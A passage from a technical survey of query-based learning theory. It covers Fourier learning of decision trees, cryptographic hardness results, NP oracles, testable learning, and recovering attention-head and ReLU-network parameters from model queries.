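Small trees have few large coefficients. The inputs that reach a leaf are those that satisfy a conjunction. A conjunction of width w, written as 1 when true and 0 when false, is a sum of 2^w parities with coefficients of 1/2^w or −1/2^w, so the absolute values of its coefficients add up to 1. A tree with s leaves adds or subtracts one such conjunction per leaf, so the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most s.

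The lecture notes *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* use this to show that coefficients with absolute value below ε/s can be ignored, because their squares add up to at most (ε/s) · s = ε. At most s²/ε coefficients are larger, which is 640 for a tree with eight leaves and ε = 0.1.

The learner finds the large coefficients, estimates their values and adds up the corresponding parities. Its hypothesis labels an input yes when the sum is negative. Wherever the hypothesis is wrong, the sum differs from the target's value by at least 1, so apart from sampling error, the hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. Servedio reports that the procedure takes time polynomial in n, s and 1/ε.

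Identifying the same trees exactly takes exponentially many membership queries, because a tree with n + 1 leaves can compute a singleton, a function with only one positive example. A singleton's Fourier coefficient is 1 − 2/2^n for the empty set and at most 2/2^n in absolute value for every other set. On this target, the search finds only the empty set and returns "always no", which meets the error limit but misses the positive example.

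Jackson extended the polynomial-time result to DNF formulas in 1997. The coefficients of a DNF formula may be too spread out for the method above, but however we weight the inputs, some parity has a correlation of absolute value at least 1/(2s + 1) with a formula of s conjunctions. Jackson's algorithm uses boosting, which combines many weak hypotheses into an accurate one. It finds a parity that does slightly better than chance, gives more weight to the inputs on which that parity is wrong, and searches again. The final hypothesis combines the parities it has found.

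Servedio's survey gives these running times for PAC learning DNF formulas with polynomially many conjunctions:

| Information available | Time |
|---|---|
| Random examples from any distribution | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) |
| Uniform random examples | n^O(log(n/ε)) |
| Membership queries, with error measured under the uniform distribution | polynomial in n and 1/ε |

### What the learner gives up

Equivalence queries require someone who can find the hypothesis's mistakes. In Shapiro's debugging system for Prolog programs, which Angluin uses as an example, this is the programmer, who in effect supplies a counterexample when she notices a wrong result. The system then traces the fault by asking about single facts, such as whether 3 is a member of the list [1, 2]. The method assumes that someone will eventually notice each fault.

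Angluin also cites Littlestone's result that equivalence queries are closely related to mistakes in prediction. A learner that predicts each answer before seeing it receives a counterexample whenever it is wrong. If it predicts by majority vote, it makes at most log2 N mistakes. For a singleton, it makes only one mistake, when the special input first occurs, but it cannot correct its hypothesis before then.

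Random examples remove the need for a teacher but reveal only mistakes common enough to appear in the sample. A hypothesis that is wrong on one input in a million passes the first batch of 530 examples with probability 99.95%. The PAC guarantee also covers only the distribution that supplied the examples.

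## Classes where queries suffice but computation does not

A learner can also fail after making enough queries, because it cannot work out what the answers imply. The standard example is a pseudorandom function. Anyone with its secret key can compute it quickly, but no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a truly random function using queries alone.

### 140 answers and no way to use them

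A family of pseudorandom functions with a 128-bit key, a 128-bit input and a yes/no output forms a class with one concept for each key. If the functions for different keys behave like unrelated random functions, a wrong key reproduces all the answers to m queries with probability 1/2^m. The expected number of wrong keys that fit the answers is about 2^128/2^m, which is 1/4,096 for m = 140. So 140 answers determine the key with probability above 99.97%.

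Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the key from the answers. Trying every key at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years.

Allowing errors doesn't make these classes efficiently learnable. Suppose an efficient learner could predict the output on fresh random inputs with 60% accuracy. We could use it to tell whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random. We let the learner query the function, then check its predictions on 1,000 fresh inputs. If the function is truly random, the fresh outputs are coin flips, so the learner gets about 500 right and almost never more than 550. If the function is pseudorandom, it gets about 600 right. By the definition of pseudorandomness, no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart, so no such learner exists. The same argument rules out any advantage over guessing that is at least 1/polynomial.

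Singletons on 128 bits form an equally large class, but they are hard for the opposite reason:

| | Singletons | Pseudorandom functions |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2^128 | 2^128 |
| Membership queries to identify the target | 2^128 − 1 in the worst case | about 140 |
| Predicting the answer on a random input | "no" is almost always right | no known efficient method does noticeably better than chance |
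| Effect of unlimited computing power | none | the learner finds the key |

Each key of a pseudorandom function family gives a function that a small Boolean circuit can compute, so a learner for small circuits would also have to learn these functions. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov (1991) credit Valiant with the conclusion that no efficient algorithm can predict general Boolean circuits, even with membership queries, if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

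### Turning a learner into a code-breaker

Angluin and Kharitonov extended this barrier to much simpler classes. Their learner can make membership queries and draw random labelled examples, and must then predict the label of one new random input without further queries.

The proof uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Each message is a single bit, and encryption is randomised, so each bit has many possible ciphertexts. The concept to be learned is the set of strings that decrypt to 1.

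In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker may have any strings she likes decrypted. She then receives a new ciphertext and has to guess the bit inside it. An attacker with an efficient learner for the concept could run it as follows:

1. When the learner makes a membership query, she has that string decrypted and passes on the answer.
2. When the learner wants a random example, she encrypts a random bit herself, so she already knows the label.
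3. When the learner is ready to predict, she gives it the new ciphertext and uses its prediction as her guess.

An efficient learner with error at most 1/4 would let an attacker decrypt a bit correctly at least three-quarters of the time. If the encryption is secure, no efficient attacker can do so noticeably more than half the time. So no efficient learner exists for any class that can express the decryption functions concisely.

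Naor and Yung had recently built the first encryption scheme that resists this attack. Later versions are secure if any one of three problems is intractable:

- deciding whether a number is a square modulo a composite number whose factors are unknown
- inverting RSA encryption
- factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 (21 = 3 × 7 is a tiny example)

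Kearns and Valiant had used these assumptions to show that learning without queries is hard, and had simplified decryption without weakening the encryption. Angluin and Kharitonov used their techniques to express decryption as a Boolean formula or a threshold circuit of constant depth. Further reductions extend the hardness result to nondeterministic finite automata (which may have several possible moves at each step), unions and intersections of deterministic automata, two-way automata and context-free grammars.

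The barrier even covers formulas that use each variable at most three times. Suppose a formula uses x1 three times. The reduction replaces x1 with three separate variables a, b and c, one for each use, and adds the condition

(a → b) ∧ (b → c) ∧ (c → a),

which holds only when all three are equal. Each new variable now appears once in the original formula and twice in the condition. A learner may query an input on which the copies disagree, but the answer is always no, whatever the original formula was. Such queries therefore reveal nothing about it.

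With an even number of copies, the condition splits into two formulas that each use every variable once. The whole formula is then an AND of three read-once formulas, meaning formulas in which no variable appears twice. Single read-once formulas are easy to learn with membership and equivalence queries, so the problem becomes hard at an AND of either two or three. Under these assumptions, some class is therefore learnable while the class of ANDs of two of its members is not. If ANDs of two read-once formulas are hard to learn, the learnable class is the read-once formulas. If they are easy, it is the class of ANDs of two read-once formulas, because an AND of two such concepts can contain three read-once formulas.

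### Why queries may not help with DNF

DNF formulas seem too weak to express decryption, so Angluin and Kharitonov treat them separately. They assume that there are one-way functions that no polynomial-size circuit can invert. Under this assumption, either an efficient algorithm can predict DNF formulas from random examples alone, or no efficient algorithm can predict them even with membership queries. (The version without queries only has to handle formulas and input distributions of polynomial complexity.)

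This proof uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can sign a new message. The argument is simplest for CNF formulas, which are ANDs of ORs. The proof turns any CNF formula φ on inputs x into a larger formula whose inputs consist of x, a signature for x, and a step-by-step record of a computation that checks the signature. The larger formula is true when φ is true on x, the signature is valid, and the record is correct. It is still a CNF formula, because each step of the record needs only a small local check and the checks are joined by AND.

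Suppose an efficient learner with queries could handle these larger formulas. We can use it to learn φ without making any queries:

1. We generate the keys ourselves. For each random example of φ, we sign x, attach the record and pass the result to the learner with the same label.
2. If the learner queries an input with an invalid signature or a faulty record, we answer no, which is correct.
3. If it queries a correctly signed x from an earlier example, we repeat the label we already have.

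Our answers to the learner's queries could be wrong only if it produced a valid signature for an x we never signed, which would be a forgery. The learner therefore gains no information from its queries beyond what the random examples gave it. The argument for DNF is the same, with yes and no answers swapped.

The result depends on the input distribution, because every random example comes with a valid signature that the learner cannot produce. Uniformly random inputs almost never have valid signatures, so the result is consistent with Jackson's algorithm, which learns DNF formulas in polynomial time from membership queries when error is measured under the uniform distribution. Angluin and Kharitonov left open whether queries help with DNF under other distributions that the learner can sample from. In their encryption argument, unlike the signature argument, the learner can generate the examples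 itself, but prediction is still hard.

More recent assumptions suggest which half of the DNF result is true. Attias, Reyzin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions*, list three under which no efficient algorithm learns DNF formulas from random examples:

- No efficient algorithm can certify that typical random formulas of a certain kind (random k-SAT) have no satisfying assignment.
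- Certain very simple generators produce bits that look random to every efficient algorithm.
- Recovering a parity from noisy equations is hard even when each equation involves only a few variables.

Combined with the signature argument, any of these implies that membership queries don't make general DNF formulas learnable.

Queries do help when a formula has few conjunctions. The second and third assumptions each rule out efficient learning from random examples as soon as the number of conjunctions grows with n, however slowly. But Alman and colleagues' method, which also uses membership and equivalence queries, takes polynomial time for up to roughly (log n)² conjunctions. This does not contradict the hardness result that uses signature checks, because those checks make the formula polynomially larger, well beyond that range.

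Attias and colleagues use the hardness of DNF to show that regular expressions are hard to learn too. These are the patterns that programmers use to search text. A conjunction translates directly into one: x1 ∧ ¬x3 on four bits becomes 1(0 ∨ 1)0(0 ∨ 1), and a DNF formula becomes a choice between several such patterns. Regular expressions describe exactly the same languages as finite automata, which the L* algorithm learns efficiently. But the smallest deterministic automaton can be exponentially larger than the expression, so a running time that is polynomial in its size may be far too long. With both random examples and membership queries, the situation is as follows:

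| Description of the target | Any distribution | Uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton | efficient | efficient |
| Nondeterministic automaton | hard | open |
| Regular expression | hard | open |
| Regular expression with intersection or complement | hard | hard |

The last entry relies on a 1993 result by Kharitonov. Under the same three number-theoretic assumptions, no efficient learner with membership queries can do slightly better than guessing on Boolean formulas, even under the uniform distribution.

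### What an NP oracle would change

In all these hardness results, someone who guessed the right hypothesis could quickly check it against the query answers. Problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly belong to the class NP. An NP oracle is an imaginary device that decides in one step whether such a problem has a solution.

With an NP oracle, a learner could find the 128-bit key from its 140 answers. It first asks the oracle whether any key that starts with 0 fits all the answers. If so, it sets the first bit to 0, and otherwise to 1. It repeats this for each remaining bit, keeping the bits already set, and has the whole key after 128 questions.

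Bshouty and four co-authors proved in 1996 that if a learner with unlimited computing power can identify a class with polynomially many membership queries, then a learner with an NP oracle can identify it in expected polynomial time, also with polynomially many membership queries. Tamon (2014), one of the five, summarises this result in *Learning with the Aid of an Oracle*.

This theorem doesn't cover Boolean circuits, because they include the singletons, which require exponentially many membership queries. But a learner with an NP oracle can identify circuits in polynomial time with equivalence queries alone. Listing every candidate for the majority vote from the previous section takes too long, so the learner uses the oracle to draw random circuits that fit all the counterexamples so far and proposes their majority vote.

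A small random sample of the candidates is enough. Suppose at least three quarters of the remaining candidates give the same answer on some input. By a standard sampling bound, the majority of m random candidates gives a different answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). For 40-bit inputs, a sample of 259 candidates keeps the probability that this happens on even one of the 2^40 inputs below 1%. Otherwise, any counterexample refutes at least a quarter of the remaining candidates, so the number of equivalence queries is still proportional to log2|C|.

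With the oracle, a learner can also identify a monotone function from membership queries in time polynomial in n and the sizes of both its DNF and its CNF. This is consistent with Angluin's exponential lower bound for monotone DNF because her formulas on n pairs of variables have n + 1 conjunctions as DNF but 2^n − 1 clauses as CNF.

Subset and superset queries can replace both the equivalence queries and the oracle. To test whether a formula g is always true, the learner asks whether ¬g lies inside the target and whether the target lies inside g. If both hold, ¬g lies inside g, which is possible only if ¬g is never true. The two queries therefore determine whether g is always true, whatever the target is, and that problem is as hard as any in NP. So a teacher who answers such queries about arbitrary formulas is doing hard computation for the learner.

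Hellerstein and colleagues, who characterised polynomial-query learning through polynomial certificates, proved a related theorem about membership and proper equivalence queries. It applies to "honest" classes, which meet a technical condition on how they describe their concepts. If such a class can be learned with polynomially many queries but not in polynomial time, then P ≠ NP. They proved this by showing that the learner can do all its computation in polynomial time with an oracle for a complexity class several levels above NP. If P equalled NP, polynomial-time algorithms could replace that oracle.

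Proving without assumptions that some class can be learned with polynomially many queries but not in polynomial time would also settle the P versus NP question. The hardness results here therefore rest on unproven assumptions, while the 2^n − 1 bound for singletons does not.

Most of these assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) gives the first lower bounds based on NP-hardness that apply whatever form the hypothesis takes. If randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, some class can be PAC learned from few random examples, but no polynomial-time learner can learn it from so few. The number of examples may be any function of the class's VC dimension, a measure of how many examples a learner with unlimited computing power needs. A polynomial-time learner that uses many more examples may still exist.

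### Finding a small decision tree

If the hypothesis must have a particular form, the computation can be hard even when the target is easy to predict. According to Servedio, Feldman showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can properly PAC learn DNF formulas, even with membership queries, unless NP = RP, where RP is a class of problems with efficient randomised algorithms. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved the corresponding result for decision trees in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*. Their learner has both membership queries and random examples from an arbitrary distribution. It is guaranteed that some tree of size s computes the target, and must output a tree of size s with at most a small constant error.

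The proof starts from vertex cover, a hard problem. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. For a graph with n vertices, Koch and colleagues define a function on n bits that is true when exactly two bits are 1 and an edge joins the corresponding vertices. If the graph is a line of four vertices, the positive examples are 1100, 0110 and 0011, and the second and third vertices form a cover.

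A tree for this function can begin by reading the bits of a vertex cover. If they are all 0, the input cannot represent an edge, so the answer is no. In every correct tree, the path on which each bit read is 0 must also read a vertex cover. Otherwise, it would miss both ends of some edge, and the all-zeros input and the input for that edge would reach the same leaf even though their answers differ. A graph without a small vertex cover therefore requires a larger tree.

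The difference is too small to detect at first. If a graph with 100 vertices and 150 edges has a smallest cover of 60 vertices, the proof gives a tree with at most 60 + 150 + 15,000 = 15,210 nodes, counting only nodes that read a bit. If the smallest cover has 66 vertices, the proof shows only that every tree needs at least 66 + 150 = 216 nodes. Koch and colleagues therefore use a padded version of the function, which multiplies every term except the 15,000 by a chosen factor. With a factor of 3,000, the first graph has a tree with at most 645,000 nodes and the second needs at least 648,000, so the size of the smallest tree shows which kind of graph it is.

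This bound applies only to trees that are correct on every input. To cover trees that make some errors, Koch and colleagues construct a distribution over a small set of inputs, under which even a slightly inaccurate tree must be large.

Membership queries don't help because their answers depend only on the list of edges, which is known from the start. Earlier hardness proofs for learning from random examples used targets built from the solution to a hard problem. A few queries to such a target could reveal the solution, so answering them efficiently required already having solved the problem. In the new proof, learning stays hard even if the learner receives the target as a decision tree. The learner then already knows the whole function, and the difficulty is finding a smaller tree for it.

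This matters because a common way to explain a trained model is to query it and fit a small decision tree to its answers. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that the problem is still NP-hard even if the tree may be larger than necessary by any fixed constant factor. The proof takes the parity of several copies of the function, which magnifies the difference in tree size.

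Other relaxations help much more:

- An algorithm by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler from 1989 takes time n^O(log s) and needs only random examples, but its tree can also have size n^O(log s).
- With membership queries, a 1993 algorithm by Bshouty takes polynomial time and outputs a formula with three layers of gates instead of a tree.
- Under the uniform distribution, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) find an accurate tree from queries in time poly(n) · s^O(log log s), which is almost polynomial.

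Nobody has improved on the 1989 algorithm for finding a tree under arbitrary distributions. *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) rules out a polynomial-time algorithm from random examples under a standard assumption, even if the tree can be any size and only has to do slightly better than guessing. The result doesn't apply to learners with queries, but Koch and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that these learners cannot beat n^O(log s) either.

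### Learners that must check their assumptions

Many of the fastest query learners work only if the inputs come from a known distribution, usually the uniform one. If this assumption is wrong, their hypotheses may be useless. Testable learning, introduced by Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, addresses this by letting the learner reject the data. The learner must output a hypothesis if the assumption holds, and any hypothesis it outputs must have error within ε of the lowest error of any concept in the class, even if the assumption is false. The setting is agnostic, meaning that the target need not belong to the class.

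Lange and Qiao, in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (December 2025), show that requiring testability removes most of the speedup from queries. If a testable learner with queries runs in time t, then some ordinary agnostic learner for the same class and distribution runs in time polynomial in t using only random examples.

Their proof uses such a learner to tell whether the labels on a set of random examples come from a concept in the class or from coin flips. In the simplest case, where the inputs are uniform and every concept answers yes on half of them, it goes like this:

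1. Choose a completely random function f, and answer all the learner's queries according to f.
2. Keep only the examples whose label agrees with f, and give the learner some of them. Hold back the rest to test its hypothesis.
3. If the learner rejects, or if its hypothesis has low error on the test examples, conclude that the labels come from the class. Otherwise, conclude that they are coin flips.

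If the labels are coin flips, each example survives step 2 with probability 1/2, whatever its input. The surviving inputs are still uniform, so the learner is not allowed to reject, but its error is close to 1/2 because it cannot predict random labels. If the labels come from a concept, the surviving inputs are those on which the concept agrees with f. The concept is perfectly accurate on them, so the learner must either reject or find a hypothesis with low error. The answers to its queries are random bits that we could generate without knowing the target, so they cannot explain why the method works. A known reduction turns any method for this task into an agnostic learner.

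With queries and uniform inputs, ordinary learning of functions that depend on only k of their n variables takes time poly(n) · 2^O(k). Finding a parity of k variables from noisy random examples is widely believed to take time n^Θ(k). If so, no testable learner for these functions can run in time n^o(k), even with queries. Lange and Qiao also show that query learners that only estimate averages, including the Fourier search for decision trees described earlier, cannot be made testable unless they also use queries in some other way.

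Queries can still improve the form of the hypothesis. In *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) use them to build a testable learner that outputs a decision tree. Earlier testable learners for this class output other kinds of hypothesis. The new learner draws its own uniform inputs, labels them with queries and fits a tree. It also tests whether small trees have similar errors on the real inputs and on uniform ones, and rejects if they do not. It runs in time (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)), essentially the same as the earlier learners.

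Lange and Qiao compare testable learning with queries to ordinary learning from examples. Ordinary learning can be easier than testable learning when both use only examples. Testably learning monotone functions under the uniform distribution takes exponentially many random examples, while ordinary agnostic learning takes fewer. Lange and Qiao conjecture that queries never give testable learners more than a polynomial speed-up over random examples, but this is still open.

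## When numerical answers help and when they do not

A value query returns a number instead of a yes or no. Suppose that a model built around the conjunction x1 ∧ ¬x3 on four bits outputs the number of literals the input satisfies. Five value queries then identify the conjunction:

| Query | Output | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | one literal is negated |
| 1000 | 2 | x1 is in the target |
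| 0100 | 1 | the target does not mention x2 |
| 0010 | 0 | ¬x3 is in the target |
| 0001 | 1 | the target does not mention x4 |

Setting one bit to 1 raises the output if its variable appears unnegated, lowers it if the variable appears negated, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This takes n + 1 queries for n bits, however many literals the conjunction contains, and the learner never needs a positive example.

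If the model outputs 1 when the conjunction is true and 0 otherwise, a value query gives the same information as a membership query, and a full-width conjunction again takes 2^n − 1 queries in the worst case. Numerical answers help when the output varies on inputs far from those that satisfy the conjunction.

Many models fall between these two cases. For example, a model might output 1 when all 40 literals of a full-width conjunction hold, with the output falling by a factor of ten for each literal that fails. With exact answers, 41 queries identify the target. If the interface rounds to six decimal places, the output is nonzero only when six or fewer literals fail, which happens on about one random input in 239,000. At 1,000 queries a second, the learner finds such an input in about four minutes on average, and then flipping each of the 40 bits separately reveals every literal. With three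 decimal places, the search takes more than a day on average.

Exact answers can also contain a lot of information. Suppose the model computes x1 + (1 − x3) and accepts any real numbers as inputs. On the input (10, 100, 1000, 10000) it returns 10 + 1 − 1000 = −989. Each variable affects a different digit, so no other conjunction on four variables gives that number, and one query is enough to identify it. A result that assumes exact answers may therefore fail if an interface rounds them.

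### Recovering one attention head

Single-head attention is a favourable case, because every part of the input affects the output. The input is a sequence of vectors, known as tokens, each with d numbers. In the version that Bhattamishra and colleagues study, the parameters are a d × d matrix W and a vector v, and the model computes a single number in three steps:

1. It gives each token x_i the score x_iᵀ W x_N, where x_N is the last token.
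2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. This operation is the softmax.
3. It outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values, where the value of x_i is the inner product x_i · v.

A single token always has weight 1, so the output on a sequence of length one is x · v. The learner queries the d unit vectors, which have a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, and reads off the entries of v.

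With two tokens, the weight of the first depends only on the difference s between the two scores. It equals σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), a function called the sigmoid. The learner can invert it, since a weight of α means that s = ln(α/(1 − α)). To find the entry W_ij, it uses the unit vector e_j as the last token and e_i + e_j as the first. The difference between the scores is then exactly W_ij, and the output is

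v_j + σ(W_ij) · v_i.

Take d = 2, v = (1, 2), W11 = 0.5 and W12 = −1. The first four queries go like this:

| Tokens | Output | What the learner works out |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | v1 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | v2 = 2 |
| (2, 0), (1, 0) | 1.6225 | the weight is 0.6225, so W11 = ln(0.6225/0.3775) = 0.5 |
| (1, 1), (0, 1) | 2.2689 | the weight is 0.2689, so W12 = ln(0.2689/0.7311) = −1 |

In the last row, the two scores are W12 + W22 and W22, so the unknown W22 cancels. Two more queries, one on (1, 1) and (1, 0) and one on (0, 2) and (0, 1), give W21 and W22. The learner needs d + d² queries in all, one for each parameter.

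If v_i is 0, the two tokens have the same value and the output does not depend on their weights. The learner then adds a second unit vector e_p with v_p ≠ 0 to the first token and obtains the sum W_ij + W_pj. If every entry of v is 0, the model always outputs 0, so no query can reveal W.

The softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so the output always depends on every score, but the effect can be too small to detect. If W12 were −40, the weight in the last row would be about 4 × 10^−18, and double-precision arithmetic would round the output to 2. The learner can avoid this by moving the tokens closer together. With (0.025, 1) as the first token, the scores differ by only 1 and the output is 2.0067.

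### Low rank, inexact answers and yes/no answers

Bhattamishra and colleagues use the same scaling to handle answers that may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. They assume that:

- the learner knows a bound B on the size of W, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- v has length at most 1
- every non-zero entry of v is at least μ in absolute value

The learner scales its tokens so that each score difference lies between −1/2 and 1/2. In that range, inverting the sigmoid multiplies an error by at most 5. The learner still makes d + d² queries, but to recover W with total error ε, the error τ in each answer must be at most a constant times με/(B²d). If v has no zero entries, and d = 40, B = 10, μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the proof requires answers accurate to about 3 × 10^−8.

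In practice, W is usually the product of two thin matrices, so its rank is at most the head dimension r, which is often much smaller than d. If the learner knows a bound on r, it can draw random vectors a and b and query the tokens a + b and b to obtain aᵀWb. By an earlier result on compressed sensing, a constant multiple of rd such numbers determines W with high probability, and the learner can find W by solving a convex optimisation problem. For d = 4,096 and r = 128, rd is about 524,000, whereas d² is nearly 17 million. This version assumes exact answers.

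Even yes/no answers that reveal only whether the output is above zero are enough under stronger assumptions. The length of v does not affect these answers, so the learner can recover only its direction, and the proof requires every entry of v to be at least μ in absolute value. For each W_ij, there is a family of two-token inputs, controlled by one number a, on which the answer changes exactly once as a grows. The learner finds this crossing point by binary search and calculates W_ij from it. Because the tokens are real vectors, the crossing point is a real number, and the learner can find it to any accuracy with enough queries.

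This step takes on the order of d² log(d/(εμ)) queries. The published proof uses far more queries to estimate the direction of v, which it does by averaging the answers on random tokens. With the same numbers as before, its bound is around 10^18 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. Repeated halving can also find the ratio of any two entries of v, so estimating the direction could take far fewer queries.

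### Several heads

A layer with several heads adds up their outputs, so different parameters can give the same function. Suppose two heads have the same matrix W and the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2). The two heads agree on the weight of each token, so together they compute the same function as one head with matrix W and the vector (1, 2), or two heads with matrix W that each have the vector (0.5, 1). A learner cannot distinguish these cases by queries, and Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that exact recovery of the parameters needs further assumptions. They show that it is possible in principle if the heads occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces.

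Kim and Kim (August 2026) change the goal instead. They merge all heads that have the same matrix, add up their vectors, and drop any merged head whose sum is zero. They prove that two models give the same output on every input exactly when their merged heads match, and that models that agree on all three-token sequences agree on every input. This also answers Bhattamishra and colleagues' question of whether any procedure can decide if two sets of multi-head parameters compute the same function. If the parameters are written down exactly, merging the heads and comparing the lists decides it.

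To find the merged heads, the learner has to separate contributions that it only ever sees added together. It picks random vectors u and q, then queries a sequence made of one token q + u followed by m copies of q. For head h, write r_h for e raised to the power uᵀW_h q, and c_h for u · v_h. The first token then has weight r_h/(m + r_h) in that head. After subtracting the model's output on q alone, the learner is left with

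R(m) = Σ c_h r_h / (m + r_h),

where the sum runs over the H merged heads. Each head fades at its own rate as m grows, so the values for m = 1, 2, …, 2H are enough to separate them.

Suppose there are two heads, one with r = 1 and c = 2 and the other with r = 3 and c = 1. For m from 1 to 4, the learner obtains 1.75, 1.267, 1 and 0.829. It looks for a linear expression divided by a quadratic one that fits these four values, and the only solution is (5m + 9)/(m² + 4m + 3). The denominator factors into (m + 1)(m + 3), so the values of r are 1 and 3, and their logarithms, 0 and 1.10, are the values of uᵀW_h q.

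The learner does not yet know which of these numbers belongs with which number from another choice of u. It finds out by querying the sum of the two directions. Say that one direction gives 0 and 1.1, the other gives 0.4 and −0.7, and their sum gives −0.7 and 1.5. The expression uᵀW_h q adds up within each head, so 0 must belong with −0.7 and 1.1 with 0.4. After 2d² − 1 rounds of this kind, the learner can solve linear equations for every W_h and v_h. With 2H queries per round and one query on a single token, the total is

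4Hd² − 2H + 1.

For d = 64 and H = 8, the method uses 131,057 queries for 33,280 parameters. The learner can choose all the queries in advance, and with exact arithmetic the method succeeds with probability one.

Precision is the main limit. Kim and Kim tested the method on randomly generated models. With answers to 180 digits, it recovered every head in every run, with errors below 10^−100. They then rounded only the answers to double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, and counted how often the method found all the heads with an error below 0.01:

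| d | H | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |

When the errors in the answers are small enough, the error in the parameters grows in proportion to them, by a factor that depends on the model. In experiments this factor varied by more than eight orders of magnitude, and provably no single factor works for all models. Part of the reason is that two heads can have almost equal matrices. Moving some of one head's vector to the other then changes the parameters a lot but hardly changes the outputs. A learner that only needs to predict the outputs can ignore this change in the parameters.

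These methods also require an interface that accepts arbitrary vectors as tokens, but users of a language model normally send text. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered only the hidden dimension and the embedding projection matrix of production language models.

### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

A ReLU unit adds up its inputs with fixed weights, subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden layer adds or subtracts the outputs of several such units. Here is one with two inputs and two units:

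F(x) = ReLU(x1 + 2x2 − 1) − ReLU(3x1 − x2 − 6).

If the learner keeps x2 at 0 and increases x1, the output is flat until x1 = 1, rises with slope 1 until x1 = 2, and then falls with slope −2. One unit switches on at each kink. The learner can measure the slope in every direction on both sides of a kink by querying a few nearby points. At x1 = 2, the slopes in the two coordinates change by (−3, 1), from (1, 2) to (−2, 3). This change gives the second unit's weights, (3, −1), and its minus sign. The position of the kink gives the unit's threshold, 6.

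*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) turns this into an exact method that finds the kinks by binary search. For m units and d inputs, it uses on the order of m · log(1/δ) + m · d queries, where δ measures how far the network is from coincidences such as two kinks very close together or two separate stretches of a line with the same slope and offset. Adding a tiny random amount to each weight makes δ large enough for the method to run in polynomial time, except with probability 2^−d.

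ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) bend at the same place, so the learner cannot tell from a kink on which side the unit is active. Earlier methods had to try every combination of sides or limit the number of units. Daniely and Granot use the fact that ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which has no kink, so the learner can pick either side for each unit and correct all the mistakes with one linear term at the end.

The result computes the same function as the original network but may have different weights. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that no query method could guarantee identical weights. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and threshold while halving its outgoing weight does not change the network's outputs. Reordering the units or adding one that never activates does not change them either.

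Jagielski and colleagues also carried out such an attack on trained image classifiers with one hidden layer. It relied on double-precision answers, and even then small errors could accumulate. In the worst case they describe, a copy of a 128-unit network agreed with the original on only 80% of inputs, but training some of the recovered parameters further raised agreement to 99.75%. The attack fails if the interface perturbs its probabilities or returns only the predicted class.

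Binary search can also fail on a network built to defeat it. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give this example with three units:

F(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − w) − ReLU(2x − 2a − w).

A function can be zero everywhere except between a and a + w, where it forms a small triangular bump. Its slope is also zero everywhere outside the bump, so the slope there doesn't show the learner where to look. If w is 0.001 and the learner knows only that the bump lies between 0 and 1, the learner needs about 1,000 queries to be sure of finding the bump.

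This bump is only 0.0005 high, so overlooking it would hardly matter. Multiplying the output by about 31,600 raises the height to nearly 16, and overlooking the bump then gives an average squared error of 1/12 over the interval from 0 to 1. Large weights can therefore make an error both hard to find and large. The number of queries a general method needs grows with the size of the weights and with 1/ε, not just with log(1/ε).

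Chen, Klivans and Meka achieve polynomial growth in both, and in the number of inputs and units, for every network with one hidden layer. Their learner reaches a mean squared error of at most ε on Gaussian inputs. It cuts a random line into equal intervals, takes the differences between the slopes in different intervals as candidate units, and fits a weighted sum of them. Kinks that are too close together to separate come from groups of similar units, and Chen, Klivans and Meka prove that a much smaller network can approximate each group.

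In the more recent *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026), the learner also needs queries to find a non-zero output, this time from a single ReLU unit. The labels may be noisy, and the learner only has to come within a constant factor of the best unit's error, plus ε. If a unit is active on a fraction p of inputs, random queries take about 1/p attempts to find an active input. The total number of queries is d times a power of log(R²/ε), plus a term of order min(1/p, R²/ε), ignoring logarithms.

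*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that even networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn without queries. Assuming that a problem from lattice cryptography is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them from random Gaussian examples with a small amount of noise in the labels.

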